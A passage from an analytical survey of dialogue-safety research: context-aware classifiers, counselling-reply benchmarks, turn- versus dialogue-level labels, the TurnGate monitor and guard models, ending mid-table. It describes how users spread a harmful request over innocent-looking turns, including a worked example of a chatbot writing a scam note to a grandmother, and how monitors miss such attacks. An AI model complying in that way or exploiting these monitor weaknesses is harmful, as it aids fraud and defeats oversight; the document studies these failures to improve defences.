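| Sensitive Topic Continuation | Calling a politician a liar when a user asks for an opinion |

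The team considered the last category too subjective and left it out of the dataset, which has 11,492 context-reply pairs. In the other five categories, 45% of the labels are "unsafe". Most pairs are posts and replies from Reddit. Others come from existing datasets or from chatbots that the team prompted with provocative messages. Before annotation, the team removed replies that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

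For Offending User, Risk Ignorance and Biased Opinion, crowd-workers then labelled the pairs in two passes. They first saw only the reply, and replies that looked unsafe were dropped. They then judged the remaining replies in context, and that judgment became the label. Three workers judged each item, and the majority answer was used.

The labels for the other two categories came mainly from software, which used one classifier to detect medical advice and another to detect expressions of agreement. When people checked a sample of 200, the automatic labels were right 92% of the time for Unauthorized Expertise and 93% for Toxicity Agreement.

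Sun and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.37 for the human labels and describe this agreement as moderate, although it is only fair on a widely used scale. Kappa was 0.50 for Offending User but 0.24 for Risk Ignorance, so a different group of workers would probably have assigned many of the Risk Ignorance labels differently.

The team then trained RoBERTa to name the category of each unsafe reply. Context raised the average F1 from 70.6 to 84.0:

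| Category | Kappa | F1 without context | F1 with context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offending User | 0.50 | 63.0 | 85.2 | 22.2 |
| Risk Ignorance | 0.24 | 59.2 | 77.2 | 18.0 |
| Biased Opinion | 0.36 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 17.4 |
| Toxicity Agreement | automatic labels | 80.9 | 94.5 | 13.6 |
| Safe | | 81.2 | 86.8 | 5.6 |
| Unauthorized Expertise | automatic labels | 90.9 | 94.5 | 3.6 |

Context mattered most for detecting replies that offend the user, since a comeback like "Aren't you?" is impossible to judge without the insult before it. It mattered least for medical advice, which a classifier can recognise from its wording. Such advice counts as unsafe from a general-purpose chatbot, whatever the user said before.

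The two categories with automatic labels have the highest scores. A classifier may reproduce another classifier's decisions more easily than people's, so 94.5 probably overstates how well RoBERTa would match human judgement there.

### The shortcut

Sun and colleagues also tested existing tools on the simpler task of deciding whether a reply is safe or unsafe. The F1 scores in the table are averages over the two classes, and random guessing scores 50.8.

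| Classifier | Input | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Reply | 5.3% | 2.3% | 40.1 |
| Detoxify | Context and reply | 58.5% | 39.8% | 59.3 |
| Perspective | Reply | 6.3% | 3.3% | 40.8 |
| Perspective | Context and reply | 62.3% | 45.1% | 58.3 |
| Dinan and colleagues' multi-turn classifier | Context and reply | 55.9% | 37.3% | 59.3 |
| BAD classifier | Context and reply | 58.3% | 25.5% | 66.5 |
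| Detoxify, fine-tuned on DiaSafety | Context and reply | 82.4% | 22.1% | 79.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on DiaSafety | Context and reply | 85.8% | 14.1% | 85.7 |

Detoxify and Perspective missed almost every unsafe reply when given the reply without its context. For Detoxify, this result is partly circular, because the team had already used it to remove replies it classified as toxic.

Both tools seem to improve a lot when they receive the context, even though they were designed for single comments. Sun and colleagues attribute this to toxic contexts, as in Toxicity Agreement, where the user has usually just said something vile. The false alarms support this explanation. With the context, Detoxify flagged 11 times as many unsafe replies as it did without it, but 17 times as many safe ones. A tool that reacts to the user's message will flag the reply whether the bot agrees with a racist or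 objects, so its recall goes up without it detecting how the reply relates to the message.

The two classifiers built for dialogue did not do much better, although their training data included context. Sun and colleagues suspect that they learned to recognise replies that sound offensive instead of using the context. Many unsafe replies in the training data are recognisable by themselves, so this shortcut eliminates most training errors and leaves few from which a classifier could learn to use context. The results on BAD fit this account, since cutting off the context there lowered performance by only 2.5 points.

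The last two rows of the table provide more direct evidence. After fine-tuning on DiaSafety, a standard RoBERTa model scored 85.7, while Detoxify, a RoBERTa model already trained on a large collection of toxic comments, scored 79.9. The earlier training on single utterances apparently made it harder for Detoxify to learn from context.

The difference is too large to be due to chance in the choice of the roughly 1,150 test pairs, but the earlier training may not explain all of it. The new system uses five RoBERTa classifiers, one for each category, and flags a reply if any of them does. The paper doesn't describe a similar setup for Detoxify. At naming categories, five classifiers beat a single one by 3.2 points (84.0 to 80.8), so part of the 5.8-point gap could come from using five classifiers. A fair test would be to fine-tune both starting models in the same setup, several times each.

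The older classifiers' weakness also affects research that relies on them. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) used a version of the BAD classifier as their main automatic measure of whether chatbot replies were safe, including replies to messages from DiaSafety. A BAD classifier missed 42% of the unsafe replies in that dataset when Sun and colleagues tested it. Meade and colleagues also had people compare the replies, which is a useful safeguard when the classifier may overlook context.

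### Checking in two steps

If learning from obviously toxic replies gets in the way of learning from context, the two jobs can go to separate classifiers. Sun and colleagues first run Detoxify on the reply alone. If it raises no alarm, their own classifiers check the reply again together with the context. Writing *c* for the context and *r* for the reply, the rule is:

unsafe(*c*, *r*) = toxic(*r*) or unsafe-in-context(*c*, *r*)

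The first step can use the large existing collections of toxic comments. The second step uses classifiers trained only on replies that look harmless, so these classifiers can't learn the shortcut.

The team used this check to compare chatbots, and the second step reversed one of the rankings. The first step, which checks each utterance on its own, flagged 6.5% of the replies from a medium-sized version of Microsoft's DialoGPT and 18.2% of those from the base version of Baidu's Plato-2, so DialoGPT looked safer. The second step flagged an average of 32% of DialoGPT's replies across the five categories and 18% of Plato-2's. These percentages include the classifiers' errors, and they don't apply to ordinary chats because the bots were replying to deliberately difficult messages.

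However, under this rule, context can turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one but never the reverse, because a reply that fails the first step isn't checked again. On Twitter, context removed the abusive label far more often than it added it, mostly because of friendly swearing. A two-step check would wrongly flag much of that swearing.

False alarms are a second problem. In the table above, the new classifier flags 14.1% of safe replies. Suppose it checks 10,000 harmless-looking replies, of which 3% are unsafe in context, about the rate on Twitter. It would catch 257 of the 300 unsafe replies but also flag 1,368 safe ones, so only 16% of the replies it flagged would be unsafe. The false alarm rate might be lower in ordinary conversation, since many of DiaSafety's contexts are provocative. An operator would still need to measure that rate on real traffic before letting the second step block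 anything.

### How much does the reply give away?

In DiaSafety, every unsafe reply is supposed to look safe by itself, yet RoBERTa reached an average F1 of 70.6 without the context. This is possible because a reply can look harmless to a person and still contain clues that it belongs to the unsafe group.

Some of these clues come from the way the team assembled the data. In Unauthorized Expertise, answers from a dataset of medical consultations were candidates for the unsafe group. In Risk Ignorance, sympathetic replies from mental health discussions on Reddit were candidates for the safe group. A classifier could be right most of the time on this data by recognising the style of a doctor or a supportive forum member, but that wouldn't work elsewhere. Sun and colleagues trained one classifier per category because a single classifier would recognise categories by topic, since talk of depression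 is rare outside Risk Ignorance. But this doesn't remove differences between the safe and unsafe replies within a category.

A stricter dataset would pair each reply with two contexts, one that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. A classifier that saw only the reply could then do no better than chance, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the context. CASE-Bench does this for requests, but none of the datasets here does it for replies.

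The gain of 13.4 points is still good evidence that a classifier can learn to connect a reply with what came before. The reply's style can't explain the gain, because it is the same in both conditions. Toxic contexts can't explain all of it either, because RoBERTa flagged far fewer safe replies than the tools that react to toxic contexts did.

DiaSafety can't test classifiers on long conversations. As Meade and colleagues note, each of its contexts is a single utterance, and the average length is about 20 words. The classifier never has to find the relevant turn among many or combine hints from several. BAD has longer conversations, but context made little difference there.

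### When a polite reply is unsafe

In DiaSafety, an unsafe reply does something recognisably bad, such as insulting the user or endorsing violence. In counselling, a friendly reply can be unsafe because it ignores what the person has said. *A Benchmark for Understanding Dialogue Safety in Mental Health Support* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines a reply as unsafe if it has little or no positive effect on the person seeking help. In one example, someone says they always fail and feel worthless, and the reply is "Did you see the new movie today?" This would be fine in many conversations, but here it counts as linguistic neglect. Humanoid mimicry is also polite but unsafe. The bot sympathises by inventing a human past, such as having written a novel that publishers rejected.

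The team collected conversations on a free Chinese counselling platform, trained a chatbot on some of them and had it reply to others. They also used questions from a public mental health site, because a message such as "Uh-huh" is hard to interpret once a conversation has been split up. Three annotators with a year of counselling experience labelled the replies in batches of 200. When their kappa on a batch fell below 0.4, they reviewed the batch and discussed their differences before continuing. Their average kappa was 0.52.

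Annotators considered 4,277 of the 7,935 replies unsafe. Linguistic neglect accounted for 83% of these, and only 19 replies contained toxic language. A classifier that looks for offensive words would therefore miss nearly all the unsafe replies.

Under the broader definition, an earlier safety measure can also be unsafe. When the BAD classifier flagged something as unsafe, the chatbot asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested a random topic. That is a safe reply to someone trying to provoke a bot, but it would fit the description of linguistic neglect if the user had just described feeling worthless.

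Qiu and colleagues gave their classifiers both the conversation and the reply. Fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa agreed with the annotators about whether a reply was safe in about 75% of 800 test replies. Two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, which were given written definitions of the categories instead of fine-tuning, agreed in 55% to 60%. Calling every reply unsafe would have scored 54%. Both GPT-3.5 versions are long out of date, so their results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do with the same definitions. The study didn't test the classifiers without the conversation, so it's unclear how much of the 75% depended on it.

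## Should a safety label cover a turn or a whole dialogue?

Most of the datasets described so far label individual replies, and annotators use the earlier turns only to interpret them. A label can also cover the whole dialogue, or mark the point where it became dangerous. A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so labels that work well for comparing chatbots may be a poor basis for deciding whether to block the next reply.

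### One conversation, three labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short, loving note from a grandson to his grandmother, and the chatbot writes one (turns 1 and 2). The user asks it to add that the grandson has lost his wallet abroad, and it does (turns 3 and 4). The user then asks for a line begging her to send money today and tell nobody, and the chatbot adds it (turns 5 and 6). Finally, the user says that the grandmother is 84 and will think the note is real, and the chatbot wishes the user luck (turns 7 and 8).

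| What the label covers | Label |
|---|---|
| Each turn in context | Turns 1 to 6 safe, turns 7 and 8 unsafe |
| The whole dialogue | Unsafe |
| The first harm-enabling turn | Turn 6 |

Until turn 7, the note could be for a short story or a leaflet about fraud, so an annotator who judges each turn by what came before it can reasonably label the first six turns safe, though a stricter annotator would mark turn 6. The dialogue-level label shows that something went wrong, but not at which turn. Turn 6 is the first harm-enabling turn, because it gives the user the finished note and the user needs nothing more from the chatbot. A classifier that followed those turn-level labels exactly would raise its first alarm at turn 7, one turn too late.

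Turn-level labels also depend on whether the annotator has read what comes next. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro et al., 2026) built a test set of conversations between a mental health chatbot and psychologists playing patients. Three other psychologists rated each user message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. They could see everything before the message, but not the chatbot's reply until they had submitted their rating. For the training data, a language model with access to the whole conversation labelled every message. Labels made with hindsight are better informed, but they can require a classifier to detect something that nobody could have known at the time. An annotator who had read turn 7 of the example would probably call turn 5 unsafe as well.

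### From turn labels to a dialogue label

If one unsafe turn is enough to make a dialogue unsafe, the dialogue-level label follows from the turn-level labels. Let *y*ₜ be 1 if turn *t* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For a dialogue of *n* turns, the label is

*Y* = max(*y*₁, ..., *y*ₙ)

The same rule works for graded labels, where the dialogue is as severe as its worst turn.

False alarms add up when a single flagged turn is enough to flag the whole dialogue. If a classifier wrongly flags a safe turn with probability *a*, and its errors on different turns are independent, it flags a safe dialogue of *n* turns with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With a false positive rate of 1% per turn, that probability is about 18% for 20 turns and 39% for 50. To wrongly flag only 1% of safe 20-turn dialogues, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per turn.

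Errors in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, because the turns share a topic and a phrase that triggers a false alarm at turn 3 is still in the classifier's context at turn 4. If the classifier flagged either every turn of a safe dialogue or none, it would wrongly flag 1% of safe dialogues. If no safe dialogue ever had more than one false alarm, it would wrongly flag 20%. Any other pattern of errors gives a rate between these two.

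Correlated errors also fall more heavily on some users than others. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of turns in one conversation in ten, perhaps those about grief or medication, and no turns in the others, the average is still 1% per turn. The share of safe 20-turn dialogues flagged drops from 18% to 9%, but the classifier flags 88% of the dialogues on those subjects.

Two studies show that flagged or unsafe turns cluster. Farinhas and colleagues' test set has 67 conversations, with an average of 16.9 user messages each. The psychologists considered 3.7% of these messages unsafe. If the unsafe messages had been scattered at random, about 47% of the conversations would have contained at least one, but only 25.4% did. Some of this clustering was built in, since the psychologists played both low-risk and high-risk patients. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026)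 looked for chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or to need the user's company. In 705 conversations from a study of delusions, a reply right after a flagged one was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to be flagged for the same behaviour.

Neither result measures false alarms, which may cluster more or less than true ones. Clustering between neighbouring turns would also have to be much stronger to lower the 18% substantially. If a false alarm made another 7.3 times as likely on the next turn but had no effect after that, the 18% would fall only to 17%. Reducing it to 10% would require a 50% chance of a repeat. An operator therefore has to count false alarms per conversation directly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) did this on about 1,000 presumably harmless chats and found rates from 0% to 20%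 after recalibrating its detectors.

Scoring whole dialogues also makes recall look better than it is. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unsafe turns and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If its errors are independent, it flags 83.5% of 20-turn dialogues that contain one unsafe turn, because it sometimes misses the unsafe turn but flags a safe one. In those cases the dialogue label is correct by accident, and a reviewer who opens the flagged turn finds nothing wrong with it.

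Labeling a dialogue by its most unsafe turn fails when harm builds up without any single unsafe turn. Akpinar and colleagues argue that one affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless while a long series of them is not. The rule would either miss the series or label every dialogue with one such reply unsafe. Their best detector flags 1.5% of replies in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. At that rate, if the flags were independent, 26% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one. They therefore propose counting flags over time, and note that nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm to users.

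Later turns can also show that an earlier one was safe. If the user in the example had said at turn 7 that the note was for a bank's leaflet on fraud, a reader of the whole dialogue would call it safe. But if a strict annotator had marked turn 6 unsafe, taking the maximum of the turn labels would still label the dialogue unsafe.

### Labelling whole dialogues

The simplest approach is to give the conversation one overall verdict. Under the prompt published with *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with companion chatbots, a judge labels the conversation "Safe" or "Unsafe", assigns one category of behaviour, and gives a rating from 1 (extremely safe) to 7 (extremely unsafe). The judge doesn't have to identify which turn was responsible for the verdict.

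*CompanionSafe* labels whole dialogues. It uses 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character and a situation that tests for one harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. Ten language models each played the companion in every setting, producing separate dialogues of 1, 3, 5 and 7 replies. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each dialogue was unsafe and, if so, cited the replies that showed it. On a sample of 390 dialogues, its verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts (kappa = 0.95).

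The average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% with one reply to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. The share varied widely by model. With seven replies, it was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. The simulated user was instructed to put pressure on the companion, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

It would be easy to conclude that chatbots become less safe as a conversation goes on. But a longer dialogue also has more replies that can go wrong, and a dialogue-level label can't separate the two explanations. The cited replies can. Among the unsafe seven-reply dialogues, *CompanionSafe* reports when the first unsafe reply occurred, and from this one can work out the risk at each stage for dialogues that had been safe until then:

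| Reply | Share of unsafe dialogues that first became unsafe here | Risk per reply, if safe so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 40.0% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 27.6% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 15.9% | 3.0% |

The risk per reply peaks early and then declines, so the rising totals mostly reflect the larger number of replies. The decline doesn't prove that a given chatbot becomes safer, because the weakest models fail early and the stronger ones remain.

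In the first row, the first reply was unsafe in 4.6% of seven-reply dialogues but 9.8% of one-reply dialogues, probably because the simulated user pressed harder when it had only one turn. Comparing the four lengths therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Knowing where a dialogue went wrong also helps to train a classifier. *CompanionSafe* turned each unsafe dialogue into two training examples. The unsafe example ends with the first offending reply, and the safe one stops one reply earlier. The two differ only in the last exchange, so the classifier has to learn what changed. Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 27.1% when fine-tuned on these pairs, compared with 45.9% when fine-tuned on the same number of uncut dialogues.

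Accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points on the 857 test examples. The published figures imply that the classifier raised 62 fewer false alarms but missed 34 more unsafe examples, with recall falling from about 80% to 74%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the operator uses the flags.

The labels are also less certain than the kappa of 0.95 suggests, because that figure is for whole dialogues judged for one named behaviour. A shortened dialogue was labelled "safe" if the judge had cited none of its replies, even though a reply could have been unsafe in some other way. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the shortened dialogues with a general policy, it agreed with only 72% of the labels derived from its own earlier verdicts.

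### Does it matter where the unsafe turn is?

A dialogue is equally unsafe whether the unsafe turn comes first or last, so a judge of whole dialogues should give both the same score. *LALM-as-a-Judge* tests this with spoken dialogues, starting from 100 harmless ones of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in each of eight categories and at each of five severity levels, and software generated the audio for the new line in the original speaker's voice. The dialogues had about 600 turns in total, which gave 600 × 8 × 5 = 24,000 unsafe dialogues, each differing from a harmless one in a single turn.

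Five people each rated the severity of 160 of the dialogues by the worst content anywhere in them. They recognised 90% of the mildest unsafe versions and all of those at the three highest levels. Like classifiers, they also raised false alarms, calling 15% of the harmless dialogues unsafe. The researchers suspect that the task encouraged this, since people looking for unsafe content tend to find it.

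The automatic judges scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For each severity level, the researchers measured how far a judge's average score fell below its average for the harmless originals, and took the smallest of the five drops as the judge's sensitivity. They also counted how many of the ten pairs of severity levels each judge put in the right order. Position bias is the difference in sensitivity between dialogues whose last turn is unsafe and dialogues whose first turn is unsafe.

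Llama 3.1 8B, which received only the transcripts, was the most sensitive judge. Its score dropped by 0.457, and it ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. But its average position bias was 0.310, about two thirds of the drop. With transcripts alone, Qwen2-Audio's score dropped by only 0.229, and its bias was 0.029. Adding the audio hardly changed the drop (0.231) but raised the bias to 0.294. The averages ignore the direction of the bias, so they don't show whether judges give more weight to the beginning or the end of a dialogue.

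These models are small and mostly from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. The sensitivity figures also seem fragile, since a second comparison in *LALM-as-a-Judge* found a drop of about zero for Qwen2-Audio with transcripts. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can do well on average even when its verdict on the same kind of content depends on where that content appears. *LALM-as-a-Judge* suggests scoring turns separately when consistency matters.

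When the label depends on one turn, a few wrong words in that turn can change it. With transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper, which got about 2% of the words in unsafe turns wrong, the drop for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.457 to 0.282, probably because the errors sometimes removed the words that made the turn unsafe.

This benchmark is precise because all the harm is in one turn and the rest of the dialogue is harmless. The same design means it can't test whether a judge recognises harm that builds up over several turns.

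### The first harm-enabling turn

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is about users who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. Its monitor, TurnGate, is meant to stop the conversation at the first harm-enabling turn. In the paper, a turn is a user's message and the chatbot's reply, so the grandmother example has four turns, and the third is the first harm-enabling one.

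At turn *t*, the chatbot has drafted a reply that the user hasn't seen yet. The monitor receives

*x*ₜ = (earlier messages and replies, current message, draft reply)

and either passes the draft or blocks it, which ends the conversation. Let *g* be the harmful goal. Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) is 1 if the information in *x*ₜ is enough for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 otherwise. The first harm-enabling turn, *t*\*, is the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1. If there is no such turn, *t*\* is infinite.

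The draft reply has to be part of the input because the same questions can lead to different outcomes. If the chatbot answers the request for a begging line with advice on recognising scams, the third turn enables nothing. If it writes the line, the user has what they need. A monitor that reads only the user's messages receives the same input in both cases and must give the same verdict, so it is wrong in one of them. (For the psychologists in Farinhas and colleagues' study, the reply was a distraction, because they were judging the user's state rather than what the chatbot was about to reveal.)

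Shen and colleagues treat the choice of when to block as a stopping problem. Each way that a conversation can end has a reward or a cost:

| Conversation | Monitor's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never blocks | Reward *u*_ben |
| Harmless | Blocks at any turn | Cost *c*_fp |
| Harmful | Blocks exactly at *t*\* | Reward *u*_hit |
| Harmful | Blocks before *t*\* | Cost *c*_early × (1 − φ) |
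| Harmful | Blocks after *t*\* or never | Cost *c*_miss |

A late block gets the same penalty as no block, since the user already has the information. The penalty for an early block depends on φ, the credit for coming close. In the main version, φ is the blocking turn divided by *t*\*. If *t*\* is 3, blocking at turn 2 earns 2/3 credit and incurs a third of the full penalty, while blocking at turn 1 incurs two thirds. A stricter version gives no credit for early blocks, and another squares the fraction.

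The scheme assigns a penalty, *c*_early, to stopping a scammer early because an innocent user could have had exactly the same conversation up to that point and would have been blocked too. The penalty for blocking harmless conversations already covers part of this harm, so the scheme arguably counts some of it twice. An operator who cares mainly about preventing misuse could set *c*_early low.

#### Data and results

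The dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. Both kinds use similar technical vocabulary, so a monitor can't tell them apart by their words alone. The dialogues come from 400 harmful and 400 harmless goals, with 20 dialogues for each goal. Shen and colleagues kept all the dialogues about a goal in the same data split, so the monitor isn't tested on goals it saw in training. The 1,200 harmful test dialogues therefore cover only 60 goals.

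The table shows the results for TurnGate and some of the alternatives. The first four are versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and differ only in how Shen and colleagues trained them. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless dialogues not blocked and the credit earned on harmful ones. Blocking a harmful dialogue too early earns partial credit, in proportion to how close the block came to the right turn.

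| Monitor | Harmless dialogues interrupted | Harmful: blocked at the right turn | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 0.699 |
| Turn labels, weighted by cost | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 0.610 |
| Dialogue labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 0.568 |
| Turn labels, unweighted | 7.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 0.361 |
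| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.2, messages and replies | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 0.288 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 0.269 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.005 |

TurnGate stops 82% of the harmful dialogues in time, but half of those blocks come early. It also interrupts one harmless dialogue in six. The two guard models let most harmless dialogues continue, mainly because they rarely block anything here.

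The monitor trained on dialogue-level labels missed fewer harmful dialogues than any other monitor in the table, but it stopped most harmful dialogues too early and interrupted 39% of the harmless ones. This is expected, because a label for the whole dialogue doesn't mark which part was still acceptable.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, turn-level labels helped only when training gave more weight to serious mistakes. Without that weighting, the model trained on turn-level labels had a combined score of 0.361, compared with 0.568 for dialogue-level labels. This contradicts the paper's claim that dialogue-level training always did worse. The unweighted model probably learned to pass almost everything, because nearly every turn in the data should be passed. TurnGate starts from the weighted model and adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the outcomes described above.

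The table provides little evidence that reading the draft reply helps, although the argument for it is sound. GPT-5.2 did better when it read only the user's messages, but the two versions also had different prompts. In one, GPT-5.2 was asked where the sequence of requests was leading, and in the other, whether the current exchange contained harmful content. Training TurnGate without the replies would test this directly, but the main comparison doesn't include such a version.

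TurnGate also works less well outside its training domain. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50% of the harmful dialogues about cybersecurity, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity. After training on cybersecurity alone, it missed 41% of those about chemistry, compared with 12% after training on chemistry. In live tests, an automated attacker that could retry succeeded on 26% of the goals with the fewest attempts allowed and on nearly 68% with the most.

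#### Who decides what is enough?

All these results depend on labels for *t*\* that language models made. One model graded responses on a four-step scale from refusal to full success. A second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the conversation was sufficient at the marked turn and insufficient one turn earlier. The account of this check mentions no chemists or security specialists and omits how often the two models disagreed. The published grading prompt also has the model judge whether a response achieves a given goal, which isn't quite the same as judging whether everything in the conversation so far is enough to achieve it.

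Sufficiency is hard even for an expert to judge. A beginner needs more help than a professional, so the same conversation can have a different *t*\* for each. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their labels estimates that may vary with the attacker's knowledge and the choice of judge. If many labels are off by one turn, some of TurnGate's early blocks may have been correct and some of its exact hits wrong. The 41.4% is therefore best read as agreement with two language models about timing.

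The definition also depends on the user's goal, which the monitor cannot observe. Shen and colleagues set *t*\* to infinity for every dialogue with a harmless goal, without checking whether its contents would help someone with a different goal. In the fake note example, the scammer and the fraud leaflet's writer have the same text from the same conversation after the third exchange. Under the definition, a monitor should block the scammer and pass the writer, but it cannot do both because the conversations are identical. A monitor can only estimate how likely the harmful goal is, and the operator has to decide how much risk to accept.

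### What the labels cost and what they are good for

Turn-level labels require many judgments, mostly of safe turns. In Farinhas and colleagues' study, three psychologists made 3,402 ratings to identify about 42 unsafe messages. They agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the messages, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.57 because so few were unsafe. Splitting a conversation among annotators also adds reading. One annotator who labels a 20-turn conversation in order reads 20 turns, but if a different person labels each turn and also reads all the earlier ones, they read 210 in total.

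A dialogue-level label needs only one judgment per conversation, though annotators still have to read all of it. Asking them where the problem began adds work, and the study of mental health conversations described earlier showed that it also adds disagreement.

Labeling the first harm-enabling turn takes the most expertise, but not necessarily the most judgments. Once the user has received enough information to cause harm, later turns can't take it back. An expert could therefore check whether the conversation up to its middle turn is sufficient, then repeat the check on whichever half contains the change, and find the turn among 20 in about five steps. Each step requires a difficult judgment about what a stranger could do with the information, which is probably why Shen and colleagues left the task to models.

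A classifier that blocks replies has to judge each one before the user sees it, using only the conversation so far. Turn-level labels assigned in context work for this when a single reply is harmful, as with an insult or encouragement of self-harm. When a user gathers harmful information in pieces, each reply may be acceptable on its own, and only a label for the first turn that enables harm shows where the classifier should stop. Dialogue-level labels are a poor choice for blocking because the monitor trained on them interrupted so many harmless conversations.

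Reviewing an account is less urgent, and a person can read the conversation before anyone acts against the user. Keeping the number of flagged conversations manageable is more important than catching the exact turn, so the false positive rate per dialogue matters most. Turn-level flags show the reviewer where to look. However, some flags shouldn't inform decisions about individuals. Akpinar and colleagues intend theirs for monitoring how a chatbot behaves across many conversations, and they warn against using them to judge particular users or conversations, because an affectionate reply from a chatbot is not evidence that anyone came to harm.

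A dialogue-level label is often enough for evaluating a model, since the aim is to measure how often the model fails under given conditions. Those conditions must include dialogue length, because a model will usually score worse over seven replies than over one. The scores of two models are therefore comparable only when the dialogues have the same length and the same simulated user.

A team that can collect only one kind of label should usually choose turn-level labels in context. It can use them to derive a dialogue-level label and find the first unsafe turn, whereas a dialogue-level label can't be broken down into turns afterwards. The exception is harm that accumulates across turns when no single turn is unsafe, because someone then has to judge the conversation as a whole.

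## How well do current guard models use a long conversation?

Current guard models can read long conversations, and the best score almost perfectly on some multi-turn tests. But in most of these tests, a classifier can recognise the harmful conversations by their topic, their length or one revealing message, so high scores are weak evidence that a guard model connects one turn with another.

### From a list of messages to a verdict

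A chatbot's software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with the speaker's role. For Llama Guard 4, the software converts this list into the plain-text input described earlier, which combines the policy, the conversation and the instruction to assess only the chosen speaker's last message. According to Meta's documentation, it then wraps the text in the chat template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where each message begins and ends. The guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any violated categories on a second line.

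The guard model receives the whole conversation in a single message and processes it like a document. In Meta's example, the user asks about the colour of an apple and then the colour of the sky, and the guard has to classify only the second answer.

Developers using Qwen3Guard have less to assemble because, in Qwen's examples, they pass the messages with their roles and the model's template supplies the policy. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the model then assesses the user's latest query or the chatbot's response. For a response, it also labels whether the chatbot refused.

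Meta's prompt for the first Llama Guard told it to assess all of a speaker's messages. For Llama Guard 2, Meta narrowed this to the last message. Suppose the user who obtained the fake note to a grandmother then asks for a birthday poem. Under the first wording, the guard should still answer "unsafe" because an earlier message broke the rules, whereas the request for a poem is safe under the newer wording. But the newer wording doesn't cover what to do when the last message looks harmless but completes a harmful plan.

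In its prompt for Nemotron Safety Guard, NVIDIA asks the model to assess "the above conversation" and give one rating for the user's message and one for the chatbot's response. The prompt doesn't specify which user message to rate if there are several.

Training also affects how a guard treats context. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes training on multilingual conversations with one or more turns. To reduce false alarms, Meta also added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse. Qwen's team generated pairs of similar prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to react to the word "make".

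The usual benchmarks mostly contain single prompts or single exchanges, so they don't show whether guard models work over many turns. In the Qwen team's tests on English prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 79.4, the newer Llama Guard 4 had 75.9, and the largest Qwen3Guard, used in strict mode throughout, had 86.2. On responses, their averages were 70.7, 67.5 and 83.6, respectively.

### Reading the full history

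The simplest design gives the guard every turn so far. The conversation usually fits, since Qwen's examples allow for 32,768 tokens. The main drawback is rereading. A guard that checks the conversation after every exchange, starting from the beginning each time, processes *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* exchanges of *m* tokens. For 20 exchanges of 300 tokens, that is 63,000 tokens, although the conversation has 6,000.

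A guard can avoid most of this repeated processing by storing its internal calculations for earlier text and processing only new text. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard does this within a reply. The Qwen team compared it with the ordinary version, which received the whole reply so far again after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token reply, the ordinary version would have to process 16,896 tokens in total, more than 16 times the reply's length. The streaming version's running time grew roughly in proportion to the reply's length.

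The saving comes with some loss of accuracy, because the streaming version has to classify each token without the rest of the reply. For the largest model, average F1 on English responses falls from 83.9 to 81.1. To avoid false alarms, the streaming version flags a reply only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. In 86% of 813 replies, its first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the problem.

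### Compressing the history

Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tested a much shorter input that keeps the user's messages and drops the chatbot's replies. The software writes the messages as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or a piece of Python code. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, either in full or in one of these formats, and tested them on 2,037 attacks from SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The table gives each model's recall, averaged over three training runs:

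| Guard model | Full history | Hyphens | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
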